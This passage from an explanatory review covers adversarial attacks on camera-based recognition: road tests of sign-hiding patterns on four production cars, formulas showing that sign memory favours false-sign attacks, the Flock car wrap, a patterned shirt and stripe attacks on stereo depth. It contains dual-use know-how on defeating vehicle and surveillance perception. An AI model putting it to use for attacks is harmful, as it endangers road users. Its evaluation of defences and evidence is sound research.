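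Randomised smoothing classifies many copies of a video with random noise added, takes the most common label and calculates a distance within which no perturbation can change that label. Xie and colleagues tested it on C3D with 1,000 noisy copies per video. Accuracy was 68.2 percent on clean videos and 16 to 18 percent under procedural noise, and the average guaranteed distance was about 0.25. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing all 602,112 values in a C3D clip by 8/255 moves the clip a distance of about 24, roughly a hundred times the guaranteed distance.

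### Protecting the camera and its link

A camera can compute a code from each frame's pixels and a secret key, and attach it to the frame. If anyone changes a pixel in transit, even slightly, the code no longer matches. The code also has to cover the time and frame number, or an attacker could replay old frames. The camera must compute the code internally, because a device on the cable could alter frames before they reached a code generator at the far end. Malicious software on the receiving computer could still alter frames after the check.

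Signing video frames does not stop attacks that use an altered object, because the object is already misleading when the camera records it. The table shows which defences apply to each point of attack.

| Protection | Altered object | Lens or light | Digital frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed frames | No | No | Yes, until the receiver has checked them |
| Lens inspection | No | Stickers and films, less reliably scratches | No |
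| Averaging frames | No, if the object moves in the picture | Fixed blobs on the lens | Constant perturbations |
| Label checked against movement | Wrong labels on moving objects | Wrong labels on moving objects | Wrong labels on moving objects |
| Second type of sensor | Hidden people and vehicles | Hidden people and vehicles | Hidden people and vehicles |

Inspecting the lens does not reveal an attack made with a lamp or projector. *Remote Perception Attacks against Camera-based Object Recognition Systems and Countermeasures* presents a check for patterns projected into the lens. The check looks for a light ghost that overlaps a detected object and uses consistency over time to remove false alarms. When it was set so that missed attacks and false alarms were equally common, each rate was at most 5 percent.

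A second sensor helps most if it measures something different. In their survey of surveillance attacks, Dela Cruz and colleagues suggest treating disagreement between a visible-light camera and a thermal one as a warning. They also describe patches and clothing that attack both at once, so adding a thermal camera makes an attack harder but not impossible. On a car, radar or lidar can reveal an obstacle that the camera misses, but the sensors need synchronised clocks because delayed data from one can create false objects or hide real ones. Neither radar nor lidar can read the printing on a traffic sign, so for signs a car depends on its camera, a map and, in some commercial sign readers, a memory of signs already detected.

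## Tests on commercial cars and surveillance cameras

Researchers discovered the memory in commercial sign readers by testing published attacks on production cars. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four recent car models whose software they could not inspect. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) had reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign reader. Two later studies had each tested their patterns on a single car model, with one attempt per pattern.

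### Thirty combinations, two successes

The four cars came from a list of five: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson, all from the 2023 or 2024 model year. Wang and colleagues agreed with the manufacturers not to reveal which four they tested, so they called them C1 to C4. C1 recognises stop signs, C3 and C4 recognise speed limit signs, and C2 recognises both.

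Wang and colleagues chose three published methods for hiding a sign, all of which had already transferred between models in physical tests. One was the method of Eykholt and colleagues, and the others came from *Seeing isn't Believing* (2019) and *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022). None of the original teams had released its code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the methods and computed each pattern on two surrogate models, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. The three methods, two surrogates and five pairings of car and sign gave 30 combinations, and they tested each in three drives.

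They drove on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons, starting about 50 metres from the sign, at 5 mph (8 km/h). An attack succeeded if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed it (before passing a stop sign, or on passing a 25 mph speed limit sign). The study therefore measured what the cars displayed, not how they drove. All four cars displayed the unaltered signs every time.

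| Method | Transfer rate in the original paper | C1, stop sign | C2, stop sign | C2, C3 and C4, speed limit sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 18.9% | 0 of 6 runs | 3 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
| *Seeing isn't Believing* | 46.1% | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
| *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* | 89.8% | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 18 |

The overall success rate was 6.67 percent, compared with an average of 51.6 percent in the original papers. The successes came from two patterns that hid the stop sign from C2 in all three runs. Eykholt's method produced one with Faster R-CNN as the surrogate, and the *Seeing isn't Believing* method produced the other with YOLOv5. Both methods failed every time when the researchers swapped the surrogates. The method with the best transfer rate between research models never worked on a car, so that rate was a poor predictor of success on these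 products.

With only three runs, a pattern that works on half of all approaches would still fail every time in one case out of eight. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2 percent of the sign readers sold in the United States in 2023, but this figure counts every car sold by five brands, and they tested one model from each of four brands. They told all four manufacturers about the results. The paper reports no explanation from the maker of C2, and the researchers could only speculate about why that car was vulnerable.

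### A memory tied to a place

Wang and colleagues tested how long the cars keep a sign in memory. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, hid it for 20 to 60 seconds and then drove the car past the spot where it had been. C2, C3 and C4 still had the sign in memory after 60 seconds in every run, but C1 never did, even after 20 seconds.

An ordinary tracker typically drops a missed object within three seconds, but these cars store a detected sign's type and position until they have driven past it, however long that takes. One short detection is enough to store the sign, so a pattern that hides a stop sign in most frames can still fail completely.

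If a pattern hides the sign in every frame during the first half of the approach and in none during the second half, its average fooling rate is 50 percent. The attack still always fails, because the car detects the sign in the second half and stores it. An attack that makes the detector find a nonexistent stop sign during half of the approach has the same average rate but always succeeds, because the car stores the false sign.

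Wang and colleagues turned this into two formulas. They divide the distance d over which the detector can find the sign into n equal stretches and measure the attack's per-frame success rate fᵢ in each:

hiding success = Π fᵢ^(d / nvt)

false-sign success = 1 − Π (1 − fᵢ)^(d / nvt)

Here v is the car's speed and t is the time it needs to store a sign, so d/vt is the number of separate chances to store it. The tests showed only that t is one second or less. With five chances and the same success rate at each, the formulas give:

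| Success rate at each chance | Hiding a real sign | Creating a false sign |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.03% | 67% |
| 50% | 3% | 97% |
| 80% | 33% | 99.97% |
| 90% | 59% | 99.999% |

The researchers then printed patterns from the three hiding methods and tested them outdoors against detectors they had full access to. Eykholt's method hid the stop sign in 56.8 percent of frames on average, but its success rate against a car with a memory, calculated with the formula, was 6.6 percent. The corresponding rates were 47.5 and 5.2 percent for *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, and 87.1 and 45.1 percent for *Seeing isn't Believing*. Eykholt's pattern worked in nearly every frame beyond 20 metres but in only 10 percent of frames between 5 and 10 metres.

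*Seeing isn't Believing* also includes an attack that creates a false sign. Against a known detector, it worked in about a third as many frames as the hiding attack. But if the system remembers the signs it detects, the false-sign attack has a calculated success rate of 87.6 percent, almost twice that of the hiding attack. On six models that the patterns were not designed for, the calculated rates averaged 64.2 percent for false signs and 12.4 percent for hidden ones. Wang and colleagues did not test false signs on the four cars, even though memory makes this attack easier.

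The hiding formula probably makes cars look safer than they are. It multiplies the rates as if each chance to detect the sign were independent, but real misses come in runs. It also counts an attack as a failure if the car detects the sign at any point before passing it. At 30 miles an hour, a car covers the last 10 metres in three quarters of a second, so a car that first detects a stop sign there cannot stop in time.

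The low speed of the road tests also made the attacks less likely to succeed. A sign that a car can detect from 30 metres away is in range for about 13 seconds at 5 miles an hour but only 2.2 seconds at 30 miles an hour. If a pattern has a 90 percent chance of hiding the sign in each second, the formula gives a success rate of 24 percent at 5 miles an hour and 79 percent at 30.

Memory doesn't explain all of the results, however. Every attack on C1 failed even though it has no such memory, and the only car the patterns fooled, C2, has one. Many of the attacks probably failed because they transfer poorly to unknown models. The road tests also left out the patterns that Wang's group had earlier designed for braking distances, because the group had not shown that they transfer to other models.

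### A wrapped Toyota in front of a Flock camera

Flock Safety makes roadside cameras that read number plates and record a vehicle's make, colour, damage and other visible details. The company says its users include more than 5,000 law enforcement agencies, according to OPB's *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (2026).

On 7 August 2026, the security researcher Bill Swearingen and the video channel Donut Media drove a 2009 Toyota Yaris past a Flock camera at the Def Con conference in Las Vegas. They had covered the car with a pattern from Swearingen's noRecognition project. Swearingen said the test proved that the pattern worked. Carscoops reported in *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota And Flock's Cameras Couldn't Tell* (2026) that the camera recorded the car but its software did not classify it as a car. Carscoops also cautioned that this was a single test and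 that the video was not yet out.

Swearingen told reporters that he had run about 31 million tests over a year and that his patterns could defeat all 11 open-source detectors he had tried. Some of these detectors are used in systems associated with Flock, according to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026). The open-source detectors are surrogates, and the tests on cars showed that success on surrogates can mean little for a finished product. Swearingen also has a commercial interest in the outcome, since the project has a Kickstarter campaign, which shows a patterned T-shirt (Tsui, *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms*, 2026).

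Donut Media's own tests gave a less favourable picture. In September, Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) reported three conditions:

| Yaris | Result |
|---|---|
| No wrap | Detected, with more than 90% confidence |
| Body wrapped | Still detected, at some moments as if the pattern had no effect |
| Body and windows wrapped | The camera did not trigger |

Swearingen said the camera saves a picture only if its confidence that it has found a vehicle is at least 75 percent, so the wrap only had to lower the confidence below that level. But the wrap worked only when it also blocked the driver's view through the windows. Carscoops suggested that the camera also relies on details such as the wheels and the car's heat.

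The coverage gives no distances, confidence scores or number of passes for the wrapped car, and it mentions no comparison with a plain wrap. Covering the windows removes one of the features that make a car look like a car, so without that comparison nobody can tell how much of the effect came from the pattern. Neither Carscoops article quotes a reply from Flock.

### A patterned shirt and an unknown police system

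The artist Simon Weckert designed a shirt in response to police cameras at Kottbusser Tor, a busy underground station in Berlin. They were the city's first police-run cameras with object recognition. *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras* (Koebler, 1 September 2026) describes Koebler trying the shirt in front of a camera connected to a large screen. The software drew a green box labelled "PERSON" around Koebler. The box disappeared when Koebler held up the shirt and came back when Koebler took it away.

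Switching the effect on and off like this is a useful control because the person, light and camera stayed the same. But the camera belonged to Weckert and ran YOLO, the family of detectors Weckert had designed the pattern for. Koebler also held the shirt up, which avoided most of the folds and turns that weaken patterns on clothing when people walk. The article reports no success rate.

The police have not disclosed which software they use at Kottbusser Tor, so it is unknown whether the shirt works there. Weckert told Koebler that he could not promise it would. He plans to make a new pattern for each new version of YOLO.

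### Stripes that change the distance

The University of Florida announced in September 2026 that regular patterns such as stripes can disrupt a stereo camera's comparison of its two views (*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds*). Sara Rampazzi led the research with two universities in Japan.

The software finds the same point in both pictures and measures how far it has shifted sideways. This shift, the disparity, gives the distance:

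distance = f · B / disparity

Here f is the focal length in pixels and B is the distance between the two lenses. For example, with a focal length of 1,000 pixels and lenses 0.3 metres apart, an object 20 metres away has a disparity of 15 pixels. Vertical stripes that repeat every 10 centimetres on the object repeat every 5 pixels in the image. The software may then match a stripe to its neighbour, measure a disparity of 20 or 10 pixels, and calculate a distance of 15 or 30 metres.

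In this simple model the error grows in proportion to the distance, because the disparity and the spacing of the stripes in the image shrink together. The same stripes could make an object 40 metres away appear to be at 30 or 60 metres. Real systems also use the edges of the object and its surroundings, which may let them find the right match.

Rampazzi's team tested several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models and found the same weakness in all of them. In one test, the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. An automated vehicle's perception system then judged part of that vehicle to be closer than it was. In its announcement, the university says the error was enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. It does not say whether the automated vehicle braked, name any of the systems or give the size of the errors.

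Repetition alone does not always work. In *DepthVanish* (2025), a patch with a simply repeated pattern barely changed the estimated distance, which was 7.1 metres instead of 7. The Florida team found that a small pattern can be enough if it is well placed. The results may differ because of the models or the patterns' layout, but it is hard to tell which without the Florida measurements.

Other researchers have tested patterns on stereo camera systems in the physical world. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) tested two recent depth models using industrial cameras mounted on a ground vehicle at 1.8 metres, to match the height of an SUV. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) covered an object's whole surface with an optimised texture. It reports that a complete set of driving software missed obstacles and planned faulty paths when the texture was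 used against it.

Unlike these optimised patterns, the stripes can occur by accident. Rampazzi pointed out that a fence can have the same effect, so the problem concerns ordinary safety as well as security. The team also changed conventional algorithms and AI models to handle repeated patterns differently, and tested the changes in simulation and on a real vehicle.

### From a wrong frame to real harm

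A wrong output in one frame is the weakest evidence that an attack is dangerous, since the next frame may correct it. An error that lasts over time is stronger evidence, and a wrong action by the whole system is stronger still. A recorded malicious use would also show that someone outside a test had a reason to choose this method and managed to carry it out. For each kind of attack, the table gives the strongest of the first three levels of evidence that tests have produced.

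| Attack | Highest level | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern that hides a stop sign | Wrong action, in simulation only | Simulated cars ran the sign; on C2, a production car, the sign stayed off the display |
| Patch that moves a tracked car | Wrong action, in simulation only | Simulated collisions and emergency stops with Baidu Apollo |
| Patterned clothing | Wrong output over time | Videos of people walking, with known detectors |
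| Car wrap | Wrong action | A Flock camera did not trigger, but only with the windows covered and with no published counts |
| Sticker on the lens | Wrong output over time | The attacker's label was the most common in five videos |
| Pulsing flashlight | Wrong action | A Wyze home camera switched on its spotlight or infrared mode in ten of ten indoor trials |
| Universal perturbation in the digital frames | Wrong output over time | Wrong activity labels in 44 of 50 runs on a test network |
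| Regular stripes and stereo cameras | Wrong output, possibly wrong action | A depth error on a real vehicle that was large enough to trigger braking |

The attacks caused collisions only in simulation. Their effects on real products were milder, such as a home camera turning on a light. In the simulations, small errors could be enough to cause a wrong action. In *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2025), a fixed pattern on another car shifted that car's estimated position by 0.31, then 0.63, then 0.91 metres as the viewing angle changed. The planning software predicted that the car was moving into the self-driving car's path and braked hard. The researchers used recorded data and simulation, which they acknowledge may not fully match conditions on the road.

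Evidence of malicious use has to come from accident investigations, court cases or police records, not from staged tests. Swearingen and Weckert gave public demonstrations, which are not evidence of malicious use. People who object to Flock's cameras also have simpler methods than adversarial attacks. OPB reported on vandalism and on a protester who blocked a camera's view with a sign on a rake.

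Some attacks would be hard to find in such records. If a camera saves pictures only of the vehicles it detects, there will be no picture of a wrapped car that it missed. Stickers on a stop sign, by contrast, remain there for an investigator to photograph after a crash.
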